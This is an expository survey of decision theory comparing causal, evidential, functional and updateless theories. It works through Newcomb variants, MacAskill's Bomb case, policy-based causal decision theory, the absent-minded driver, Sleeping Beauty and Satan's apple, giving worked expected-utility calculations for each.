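CDT: Σ P(w | do(a), o) × u(w)

FDT: Σ P(w | do(F(o) = a)) × u(w)

The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates only what depends on it. CDT sets the physical act and follows its effects. FDT sets the output of the function, which changes both the act and any prediction that someone made by working out the function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this wider relation subjunctive dependence, which includes causation but not mere correlation.

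They use a blackmail case to show how FDT differs from EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to ask her for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean that she has no termites. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying has no effect on termites. If the chance of termites is 10 per cent, a homeowner who pays such letters has an expected loss of $100,900, and one who throws them away has an expected loss of $100,000. CDT and FDT both recommend throwing the letter away.

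The third formula shows another difference between FDT and the other theories. The agent uses the observation *o* only as an input to the function, not to rule anything out. When she sees a full box, she asks what would follow if her function returned "take both" for the input "full". The predictor would have foreseen that, and the box would probably be empty. So she compares 990,010 with 11,000, even though she can see the million, and leaves the $1,000 behind.

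Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, ranks whole policies. We can write the value of a policy *f* much as we did for the doctor:

EU(f) = Σₒ Σₛ P(s, o; f) × u(f(o), s)

The only change is that the probability now depends on *f*. It is the chance that state *s* and observation *o* occur if the agent follows *f*. What the agent would do with a full box affects her chance of seeing one, so this sum, unlike the doctor's, does not divide into independent parts. In comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski says that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for theories of this kind and that UDT is the more concrete example. Yudkowsky and Soares say they too prefer a version that ranks policies.

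UDT ranks policies and judges acts by the best one, so it is rule evaluation in the full sense. Meacham's cohesive decision theory is a similar view in the academic literature. FDT is harder to classify, and MacAskill complains that its proponents leave unclear whether they are assessing acts, agents or procedures. In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, we could read FDT as a theory about acts with an unusually wide notion of what depends on them. Schwarz shows why this reading fails in other cases. FDT recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer because blackmailers seldom approach people who would refuse. It therefore assesses refusal mainly by situations in which there is no blackmail and nobody refuses. An act of refusing can't have consequences in a situation where it never happens, but a policy of refusing can, so in such cases FDT is evaluating one entry in a policy.

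### A live bomb

MacAskill devised a case in which following the best policy is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. If the simulation had chosen Left, he would have put no bomb there. In a note, he explained that he had predicted Right and had therefore planted the bomb. His predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict her again, so she has no reputation to protect.

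CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends taking the Left box, which contains the bomb, because if the agent's function returned "Left", the simulation would have done so too, and the box would almost certainly have been empty.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the result depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty box on the left, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when there is a bomb in it. An agent with that policy pays $100 only if the predictor has made a mistake, and she never burns. MacAskill's result requires that the simulated agent saw a bomb, so that the predictor was predicting what the real agent would do on seeing one.

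In that version, suppose that dying is as bad for the agent as losing *D* dollars. The expected losses, judged before the prediction, are:

Take Left even if there is a bomb: *D* × 10⁻²⁴

Take Right if there is a bomb: about 100

The fatal policy is better unless *D* is more than 10²⁶ dollars, about a trillion times the world's annual output. If *D* is a billion dollars, the policy has an expected loss of a millionth of a billionth of a dollar. People accept far greater risks of death to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop. An agent can't reasonably reject the policy in advance just because she values her life highly. But when she has to carry it out, she can see the bomb, so she is no longer accepting a tiny risk.

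MacAskill's objection relies on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If the agent knows what state the world is in and what utility each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need to estimate probabilities, so he thinks every plausible decision theory should satisfy the principle. Some people reply that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that we could restate the principle for agents who are nearly certain.

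The principle rules out walking into the bomb, but it also implies that the hitchhiker should keep her money once she is home and that the agent with two full boxes should take both. It is act evaluation applied to cases of certainty, so a defender of rule evaluation has already rejected it. The Bomb case still shows how much the agent may have to sacrifice if she rejects the principle.

The agent who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box has the million because she is disposed to leave the $1,000. The agent facing the bomb has gained nothing from being disposed to take Left. Her policy would have saved her $100 if the predictor had predicted her choice correctly, but he did not. Gauthier's later test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, would separate these cases if we extended it to dispositions that nobody deliberately adopted. UDT treats them alike because it weights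 each possibility by its prior probability, regardless of which one has come about.

Demski defends the verdict on Bomb by asking how the agent got into the situation. He thinks nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying a procedure that would predictably put agents into it. He calls this procedure the construction and judges agents by how well they do across all the cases it produces. MacAskill's description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so the construction includes all the cases in which the predictor is right. Out of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns and the others pay nothing.

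Demski's requirement is reasonable for comparing kinds of agent, since we cannot say which kind does better without knowing what situations each will face. It is less useful to the agent in front of the bomb, who can accept everything Demski says about the construction and still ask why the other cases should matter to her now that she knows she isn't in any of them.

### Supposing the impossible

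FDT also has a technical difficulty, even in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem. The agent has to consider what would happen if her decision function returned something other than its actual output. A mathematical function could not have had different outputs, so this is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336.

Schwarz doubts that such suppositions make sense. Mathematicians sometimes suppose a falsehood, but they do so to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. On that model, if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The agent's probabilities would also become incoherent, because she would treat the supposition as true while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that it is false. It is also unclear what she may hold fixed. If her function gave a different answer in this problem, it might also give different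 answers in others, and FDT could then recommend an act here because of the benefits of some other act elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about unresolved conjectures, although one side of each question is impossible. That seems to me easier than what FDT requires, because someone who does not know whether a conjecture is true can take both possibilities seriously. An agent who has worked out that her function returns "one box" must still consider what would follow if it returned "both".

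MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which functions a physical object computes. His example is a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator gives the negative of the right answer. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, both calculators compute the same function in different notation. The physical facts alone do not determine which interpretation is correct. Whether a predictor has run the agent's own algorithm may depend on a similarly arbitrary choice of interpretation, and under FDT the number of boxes she should take may depend on that choice too.

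Most predictors would not need her algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where she comes from. Under FDT this is mere correlation, so she should take both boxes, but the usual case for taking one box does not seem to depend on the predictor's method. MacAskill also imagines a series of cases that runs in tiny steps from a simple physical process to a full simulation. At some step, FDT's recommendation must switch from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that so small a change could matter.

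A pragmatic version of FDT, which appeared in July 2026, tries to avoid these questions. The agent begins with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for a mapping between her own choices and some other process, such as a simulation, using the ordinary methods programmers use to check that two programs do the same job. If she finds a mapping she can use to her advantage, she chooses as if for both processes, allowing for the chance that the mapping is mistaken. The two calculators correspond once she relabels their outputs, so she does not need to settle what they "really" compute. Her choice does not correspond to her nationality in this way, so she takes both boxes from the predictor who asks where she comes from. Her choice still switches somewhere in MacAskill's series, at the point where she first finds a mapping she can use.

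This makes FDT easier to apply, although what an agent should do then depends partly on which mappings she can find. It does not help with the Bomb case, because the predictor's simulation matches her almost perfectly.

Schwarz gives another counterexample, which involves no prediction. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, his father would probably have had none.

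Suppose a miserable life is worth 20 to him, a happy one 100, and never existing 0, and he is 90 per cent confident that his father followed FDT. If FDT recommends having children, he gets 20. If it recommends having none, he can expect 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. FDT therefore recommends having children, although this makes him miserable. Under CDT, he compares 20 with 100 and has none. A defender of FDT can say that the son owes his existence to the policy, as the hitchhiker owes her life to hers. But the driver responded to what he saw in the hitchhiker, while the father knew nothing about his son and only used the same theory.

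### A policy as a physical cause

Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose something mathematically impossible when she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which could have been true. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a thesis on decision theory for AI systems, Barnett builds a theory on this idea and calls it policy-based causal decision theory.

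Barnett represents the agent's policy as a physical thing, such as a program's source code or a pattern of neurons. The policy exists before the prediction and causes both the prediction and the act. The agent evaluates each act by supposing that her policy is to perform it and following the ordinary causal effects of having that policy, so she doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. In Newcomb's problem, a policy of taking one box causes the predictor to expect one box, so it is worth 990,000, while a policy of taking both is worth 11,000.

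A natural objection is that the agent cannot choose a policy she already has. Barnett answers that a policy is a collection of acts, one for each decision problem, so anyone who is free to choose the acts is free to choose the policy. A causal decision theorist can accept that the agent chooses today's act but deny that, by doing so, she chooses how her brain worked last week. If she supposes a different policy, she also supposes a different past, and defenders of the theory need a reason to count that past as within her control.

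Because Barnett's theory is based only on causal influence, it matters how a copy came to exist. Suppose two programs with the same algorithm play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. If a professor wrote the algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each built a program from it, the writing on the board is the policy. It causes both programs' choices, so each program should cooperate. If the professor instead asked the students to use their favourite decision theory and they happened to write the same algorithm, neither program's policy affects the other's choice, so each should defect. FDT recommends cooperation in both cases. In the Bomb case, Barnett's theory seems to recommend Left if the predictor copied his simulation from the agent. But if he wrote it independently before she existed, her policy had no influence on it and she may take Right.

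Barnett also qualifies an argument that Yudkowsky and Soares give for taking one box. They hold that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had committed yourself. Barnett's counterexample is a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the customer. Last year the customer could have preregistered for a $100 discount, but she can't remember whether she did. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. But if the probability that she preregistered is *p*, joining now is worth 50*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 50 dollars, so she should stay away if *p* is less than a half. Barnett's theory gives this answer because it compares policies that differ only in what the customer does now, without changing her uncertainty about last year.

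But the theory requires her to ignore some things she knows for certain. A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will give her $1,000,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $5 after tails. It lands tails, and he asks for the $5. Under CDT and EDT she should refuse, because she knows she can no longer get the million. Barnett argues that an agent should ignore observations made after her policy was in place, even when she is certain of them. A policy of paying is then worth ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,997.50, so she should pay. If the psychologist had kept tossing the coin until it landed tails, she would have had no chance of the million and should refuse.

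Like the agent who sees the bomb, she gets nothing in return for following her policy. But she pays only $5, and many people find that much less strange than burning to death. Those who accept one verdict and reject the other need to explain why the size of the loss should matter, since the policy has the higher expected value in both cases.

### The exchange of 2026

The argument resumed in June 2026, when the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked FDT as empty and wrong in another piece called *Functional Decision Theory*. He also said that academic decision theorists almost unanimously reject it. The charge of emptiness extends the objection about impossible suppositions. A real predictor would use an algorithm similar to the agent's but not identical to it. Applying FDT then requires knowing what that algorithm would return if the agent's returned something else, and Bentham's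 Bulldog thinks there is no answer to that question. If so, FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem.

A new example is meant to show that FDT is wrong. A predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and simulates each person to find out whether, thirty years after waking, they would painfully cut off one of their own legs. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time and wakes only those who would. Someone who has been awake for thirty years gains nothing by cutting off her leg, yet according to FDT she should do it.

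Defenders of FDT cannot dismiss this case as a rare error by the predictor, because he probably predicted her correctly, and she has had thirty years of life as a result. The case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with a leg in place of $1,000. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because she benefited from being a payer has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply here. If thirty years awake are worth more than a leg, the explanation can't be that the policy left her worse off overall.

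A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, defends FDT by limiting the problems that should be used to test a theory. In these problems, the agent must know what simulations of her there might be, and predictors must respond to her choices rather than to her decision theory. One apparent counterexample to FDT is a game in which the agent gets $1,000,000 only if a simulation of her would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the simulated agent knows what the game is, FDT tells her to take both boxes, and the real agent leaves with $1,001,000. FDT loses only if the predictor deceives the simulated agent about which game she is in. Every game that uses such a deception against FDT has a counterpart that uses it against CDT, so the post argues that these games cancel out and only games without deception should count.

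The cancellation depends on giving each game and its mirror image equal weight, which a critic need not do. A commenter doubts that CDT and FDT are rivals. On this view, CDT identifies the best act in a particular situation, while FDT identifies the best algorithm across all situations. Newcomb's problem then seems paradoxical because a rational algorithm can produce an irrational act.

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, turns a similar division into a practical proposal. Everyone agrees that committing yourself before a prediction can be beneficial. Schmied therefore suggests making one general commitment now, to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who makes this "great commitment" acts as FDT recommends, but she doesn't have to believe that her acts are rational when she performs them. She can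 pay the driver while thinking that it would be more rational to keep the money.

In Schmied's version of the Bomb case, the safe box covers the agent's living room in glitter. She weeps and reaches for the glitter, but loyalty to her past self leads her to take the bomb. This makes the choice easier to imagine but no more attractive. The proposal is close to Parfit's rational irrationality, but it replaces many separate dispositions with a single "great commitment". MacAskill's preferred view, which assesses acts and dispositions separately by their expected utility, also lets an agent endorse a disposition while condemning the acts it leads to. Schmied objects that dispositions formed in advance may not cover situations nobody anticipated, whereas the great commitment covers them automatically.

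Schmied does not ultimately accept this framing and thinks FDT's defenders are closer to the truth. Wei Dai objects that it is too soon to give up the word "rational". He would prefer an account of rationality under which an agent can always simply do what is rational, and he wants that possibility ruled out before conceding that people should force their future selves to be irrational.

The commitment can also affect only predictions made after it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that CDT advises an agent to change her way of choosing for future problems of this kind, but to keep following CDT in any already under way. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor may have filled the box or left it empty before the agent thought of committing herself. In that case, her reason for committing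 is no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

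## The absent-minded driver: one rule applied at two indistinguishable moments

An agent's best plan and best acts can differ simply because she forgets where she is, even if nobody predicts what she will do. Piccione and Rubinstein showed this with a driver who sits in a bar planning his way home. Getting home is worth 4 to him, and he must leave the highway at the second exit to do so. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

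He would like to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, but he could never tell which half of that plan applied. Any rule he adopts in the bar has to cover both exits. "Always leave" gives him 0 and "always continue" gives him 1. Tossing a coin at each exit is better than either, with an expected utility of 1.25. More generally, if he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected utility is

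EU(p) = p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. His best policy is therefore to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

Tossing a coin could never have helped the doctor who gave the medical test, but it helps the driver because it sometimes makes him act differently at two places he can't tell apart. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the practical example of a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones, with no contact between the copies. If every copy shows the same content, the designers learn very little about what people like, so each copy should choose its content at random.

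### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose first that the driver has no coin to flip. His best plan is never to leave, which guarantees a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him past both. Leaving now is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon his plan, although his aims are the same and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. His reasoning is also unstable. If he leaves whenever he sees an exit, this must be the first one, where leaving is worth 0, and he ought to continue.

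A random device does not remove the conflict. Suppose he planned to continue with probability 2/3. Over three such trips he would reach the first exit three times and the second twice on average, so his credence (his degree of belief) that this is the first exit should be 3/5. If he now chooses a new probability *p* for this exit and any later one, he can expect

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

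His expected payoff is 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3 and 1.8 if he switches to 1/3. But switching would also change how often he reaches the second exit, and so his credence that he is there now. The only probability he would not want to revise is 4/9, which had an expected payoff of just 1.19 when he was planning in the bar.

### Changing one choice at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is. If another exit lies ahead, he will decide about it when he gets there, and if he has already passed one, he can't change what he did. So when he compares his options, he should vary only his choice at this exit and hold the probability of continuing at the other fixed at the planned 2/3.

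If this is the first exit and he continues, he has a 1/3 chance of 4 and a 2/3 chance of 1 at the next, which is worth 2. His options are then:

| | First exit (credence 3/5) | Second exit (credence 2/5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Since both acts are worth 8/5, every way of randomising between them is too, and he has no reason to depart from his plan.

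This is no coincidence. If he continues with probability *p* at the other exit, his credence that this is the first one is 1/(1 + *p*). The expected payoff from continuing now then exceeds that from leaving by (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*). The numerator is the slope of the curve he used in the bar, which is zero at the best plan, so neither act is then better than the other. Piccione and Rubinstein had made the same calculation in their original article, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, and proved that an optimal policy always passes this test. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the approach to games with several players and shows that an equilibrium of this kind always exists.

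The trip is worth 4/3 to the driver in the bar but 8/5 on the road. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, explain the difference with the example of a car that takes each of two exits with probability ½ when it reaches it. A passenger who can't tell the exits apart may buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the trip, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, her credence that the car will pass both is 1/3, so a ticket gains $3.33 on average. She would therefore refuse a ticket before the trip and buy one on the road, although she learns nothing surprising in between.

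Yet she makes no mistake. A ticket is a bad buy at the first exit and a good one at the second, but she has to treat the two alike. Buying at every exit has an expected gain of $5 per trip, because she buys two tickets whenever the car passes both. The driver's figure of 8/5 has a similar explanation. It is the average of his trip's value at the first exit, 4/3, and at the second, 2, weighted by his credences about which exit he is at.

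### Stable policies that are not best

The calculation by Aumann and his co-authors shows that act evaluation permits the driver's best policy but gives him no positive reason to follow it, since by his own reckoning leaving outright would be just as good. Wei Dai points out, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, that no policy passes their test if the driver has no random device. A driver who expects to continue at the other exit should leave at this one, and a driver who expects to leave there should continue here. The test therefore rejects "always continue", even though it is the better of his two plans.

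In other problems too many policies pass. Suppose that the first exit is worth 3, the second 0 and the motel 4. The value of a plan is then 3(1 − *p*) + 4*p*², and three plans are stable:

| Planned probability of continuing | Value in the bar | Leave now | Continue now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3/8 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

Continuing at both exits is the best plan, and leaving at the second is the worst. A driver who expects to leave at every exit is right to leave at this one, because if he continued he would leave at the next and get 0. He would do better to continue at both, but he considers changing only one choice at a time.

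Tewolde and colleagues prove that the policies stable in this sense are exactly those that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and in this example the worst policy also meets them. A practical argument for accepting a stable policy anyway is that finding the best one is NP-hard, even if the agent has only one kind of situation to plan for, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Programmers can instead look for a stable policy by gradient descent, making small improvements until none is left.

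In the driver's case, though, finding the best policy is easy. Wei Dai asks why Aumann and his co-authors did not simply tell the driver to remember his plan, or work it out again, and carry it out. Updateless decision theory recommends this. A driver who follows it maximises 4*p* − 3*p*² at the exit, as he did in the bar, and needs no opinion about which exit he has reached. Wei Dai admits that this does not satisfactorily explain what the driver should believe. Piccione and Rubinstein agree about what he should do, calling commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they do not think this resolves the conflict between the two ways of reasoning.

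### What the driver controls and where he thinks he is

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) question the step of holding the choice at the other exit fixed. Aumann and his co-authors accept that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other". If so, why should the driver treat a change of mind as a single event, when he may soon face an identical exit and reason the same way?

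Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes avoiding the question by modelling the problem differently. Gilboa holds that no agent should face the same decision twice on one journey, and so replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may come first and each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must follow the same policy, the only equilibrium is again to leave with probability 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone thinks of himself as two people. The new game also has an equilibrium that the driver could never reach, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because the agent who continues comes first half the time.

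This is close to the dispute over Newcomb's problem, with the driver's other self in place of the predictor. A follower of CDT holds his choice at the other exit fixed, while a follower of EDT treats his choice at this exit as evidence of his choice at the other, and so evaluates each probability as if he used it at both. Neither theory settles what he should do until he has a way to divide his credence between the exits.

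The driver can calculate his credence that he is at the first exit by counting exits, which gave 3/5, or by counting journeys. To count journeys, he gives each complete journey the probability it had in the bar and divides that probability equally between the exits on the journey. If he continues with probability 2/3, one journey in three ends at the first exit and the other two reach both exits, so his credence is 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3. Leaving now is then worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so a follower of CDT would abandon the best plan.

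The policies that result from each combination are as follows, as probabilities of continuing:

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Counting exits | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Counting journeys | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Each theory therefore supports the best policy when combined with one way of counting and rejects it when combined with the other. A commenter on Wei Dai's post explains the 0.53. If the driver counts exits and also varies both choices together, he counts a journey past two exits twice, although he receives its payoff only once. If he counts journeys instead, a follower of EDT maximises 4*p* − 3*p*² again. In the variant where the first exit is worth 3, he would choose the best of the three stable plans. This advantage holds only in problems with one kind of situation. When there are several, Tewolde and colleagues have him change his behaviour in one kind at a time, so he too can get stuck with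 an inferior policy.

The two ways of counting correspond to the two main positions on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first waking. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of all wakings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she has learned nothing about the coin. *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver* treats both problems in a single framework and favours the thirders.

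Piccione and Rubinstein show that counting journeys can lose an agent money. Suppose Beauty is a halfer and can bet at every waking, winning $1.10 if the coin landed heads and losing $1 if it landed tails. She expects to gain 5 cents from each bet, so she always accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, which makes her average loss 45 cents. The argument assumes that she evaluates one bet at a time. If she reasons as EDT recommends, she realises that she will accept either every bet or none, and refuses.

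### Being the prediction

CDT permits the driver's best policy because he is uncertain which exit he is at. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines whether similar uncertainty would make CDT permit the best policy in problems with predictors.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, and she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is real. If she gives the two possibilities equal credence, the expected value of taking one box is higher by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so a follower of CDT takes one box.

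The Bomb case shows that this need not settle what to do. In the version where the simulated agent also saw a bomb, an agent who sees one may be in the simulation. If she expects to take the Right box, she is as likely to be real as simulated. Taking Left would then either save $100 or burn her to death, so she keeps to Right. If she expects to take Left, the predictor almost never plants a real bomb, so she is almost certainly in the simulation. If she took Right there, he would plant a bomb, and the real agent would take Left and burn to death, so she keeps to Left. Both policies are stable, and CDT does not determine which one to follow.

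Many predictors don't simulate anyone, so Cooper and his co-authors use a more general model, in which some "dependant" acts at each of a series of states. A dependant may be the agent herself, a twin, or a predictor. A dependence function specifies how likely each dependant is to perform each act, given the agent's policy. A theory of self-locating beliefs then assigns her a credence in being at each state, and specifies how her act there would influence what the dependant does. These beliefs must not depend on her utilities, so she can't adopt whatever beliefs would justify the act she wants. A policy is "ratifiable" if, given these beliefs and the assumption that she follows it everywhere else, CDT ranks no act above those the policy might select.

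Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

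Dorothea can think of this as the result of Theodora simulating her three times on each occasion. Theodora then copies the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by counting decisions Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is in a simulation. Three policies are then ratifiable. She can always defect, which is worth about 2.08, cooperate with probability 0.88, which is the best policy and worth about 2.19, or cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy and worth about 1.68.

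A finite number of simulations can't reproduce every dependence function. Suppose a twin cooperates with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's own probability of cooperating. She is then certain to cooperate if *p* is ½ and certain to defect if *p* is 0. But a finite sample of the agent's acts will sometimes contain only defections even when *p* is ½. Someone who sees only that sample can't tell it from one where *p* is 0, so she can't respond differently to the two cases.

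To cover such cases, Cooper and colleagues drop the simulations and assign credences directly:

P(s) = ρ(s)N(s) ÷ Σ ρ(s′)N(s′)

Here *N(s)* is the expected number of times state *s* occurs, and *ρ(s)* is a weight that reflects how strongly the dependant at *s* responds to small changes in the agent's policy. If every dependant is an exact copy of the agent, the weights can all be 1, and the formula reduces to counting exits. They prove that if the dependence functions are differentiable (roughly, smooth), a policy is ratifiable on these credences if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise its expected utility at first order. The best policy always meets this condition.

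So a follower of CDT can endorse the best policy in a very wide range of problems, but I find it hard to regard these credences as her actual beliefs about where she is. In a second version of the twin case, a drug sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random. One permissible set of weights gives her a credence of 1/6 that she is herself, and another gives 1/3. The same policies are ratifiable under both, including the best one, whereas a thirder and a halfer disagree about a probability. The credences seem to be a way of writing the slope of the policy's value as degrees of belief.

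The method assumes that the dependants randomise independently each time they act, and Cooper and his co-authors show that it can't do without this assumption. It also fails for some abrupt dependences. Suppose a predictor fills box B if and only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least ½. Her best policy is to take one box with probability exactly ½, which gives her an expected $1,000,500. CDT permits this only if she is indifferent between the two acts. If her credences make her indifferent when the transparent box holds $1,000, they won't when it holds $2,000, provided that she gives some credence to being the real agent. The best policy is the same in both cases, and her credences can't change with the prize, so they fail to make her indifferent in at least one case.

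Cooper and his co-authors prove the stronger result that, in a single problem, the best policy is not ratifiable on any theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two modest conditions. The agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and must think that her act makes the copy more likely to do the same. She must also give no credence to being in a state that has no chance of occurring.

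## Satan's apple: good choices that add up to a disaster

The absent-minded driver gets into difficulty because he cannot tell two exits apart. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents a puzzle in which Eve always knows where she is, nobody predicts her choices, and her preferences never change. Each choice she makes improves her position, but she still ends up far worse off because the series of choices has no end.

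Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and so on forever. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds numbers to the case by giving each piece a value to Eve equal to its share of the apple, so the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Satan offers her the first piece in a minute's time, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so she has been offered every piece within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

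Suppose the other pieces she takes have a total value of *x*. Her choice about the first piece then looks like this:

| | Takes finitely many others | Takes infinitely many others |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first piece | *x* + 0.5 | *x* + 0.5 − 10 |
| Refuses it | *x* | *x* − 10 |

Accepting is better by 0.5 in both columns, since one extra piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. The same argument applies to the second piece, with a gain of 0.25, and to every later one. If Eve thinks her choice about one piece neither affects nor indicates her choices about the others, both CDT and EDT recommend accepting each piece. If she accepts them all, she gets the whole apple, worth 1, but loses Eden, so her total is −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0.

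A finite apple doesn't cause this problem. If there were 100 pieces and Eve had to leave only if she took all of them, she would take 99 and refuse the last, because that refusal would save her 10. The infinite apple has no last piece, so she can't work backward from it, and no single refusal can keep her from having to leave.

### No best plan

If Eve takes the first *n* pieces and then stops, her total is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. One piece gives her 0.5, two give her 0.75 and ten give her about 0.999. Adding one more piece always improves a finite plan, so no finite plan is best, and every infinite plan is worth −9 or less. Her total approaches 1 as *n* grows, but taking every piece is worth −9. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of gap "discontinuity at infinity".

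In the finite problems discussed earlier, an agent who never forgets can check a plan by changing one choice at a time. For Eve, the only plan that passes this check is "accept everything". Refusing the first piece would reduce her total from −9 to −9.5, and refusing any other piece would also reduce it. Under every other plan, she refuses some piece that she would do better to take. The only plan that passes the check is therefore much worse than refusing the whole apple.

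If Eve had to announce her complete selection at once, she could easily avoid disaster. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her with someone choosing an outfit for a party. This person's green trousers go better than her other trousers with whatever else she wears. If she has finitely many outfits, one must be at least as good as all the rest, and it will include the green trousers. If she has infinitely many, there may be no best one, so the argument fails. Eve should therefore not conclude that she should select every piece just because selecting each one is better than leaving it.

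It is still unclear which pieces Eve should take. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest a very large finite number, and accept that no particular number is the right answer. Meacham adjusts the standard theory so that, when no act is best, the agent may choose any act whose value is within some tiny amount of the upper limit. If that amount were a thousandth, Eve could stop after ten pieces.

### One piece at a time

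When Satan offers the pieces one by one, what Eve should do depends on how she expects each choice to influence later ones. If she is sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse the rest, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that each choice has no influence on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece, even though this leads to her expulsion.

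A plan doesn't change this conclusion if she can still abandon it. Suppose she resolves to take only a million pieces. When Satan offers the next one, she will still gain a little by accepting it.

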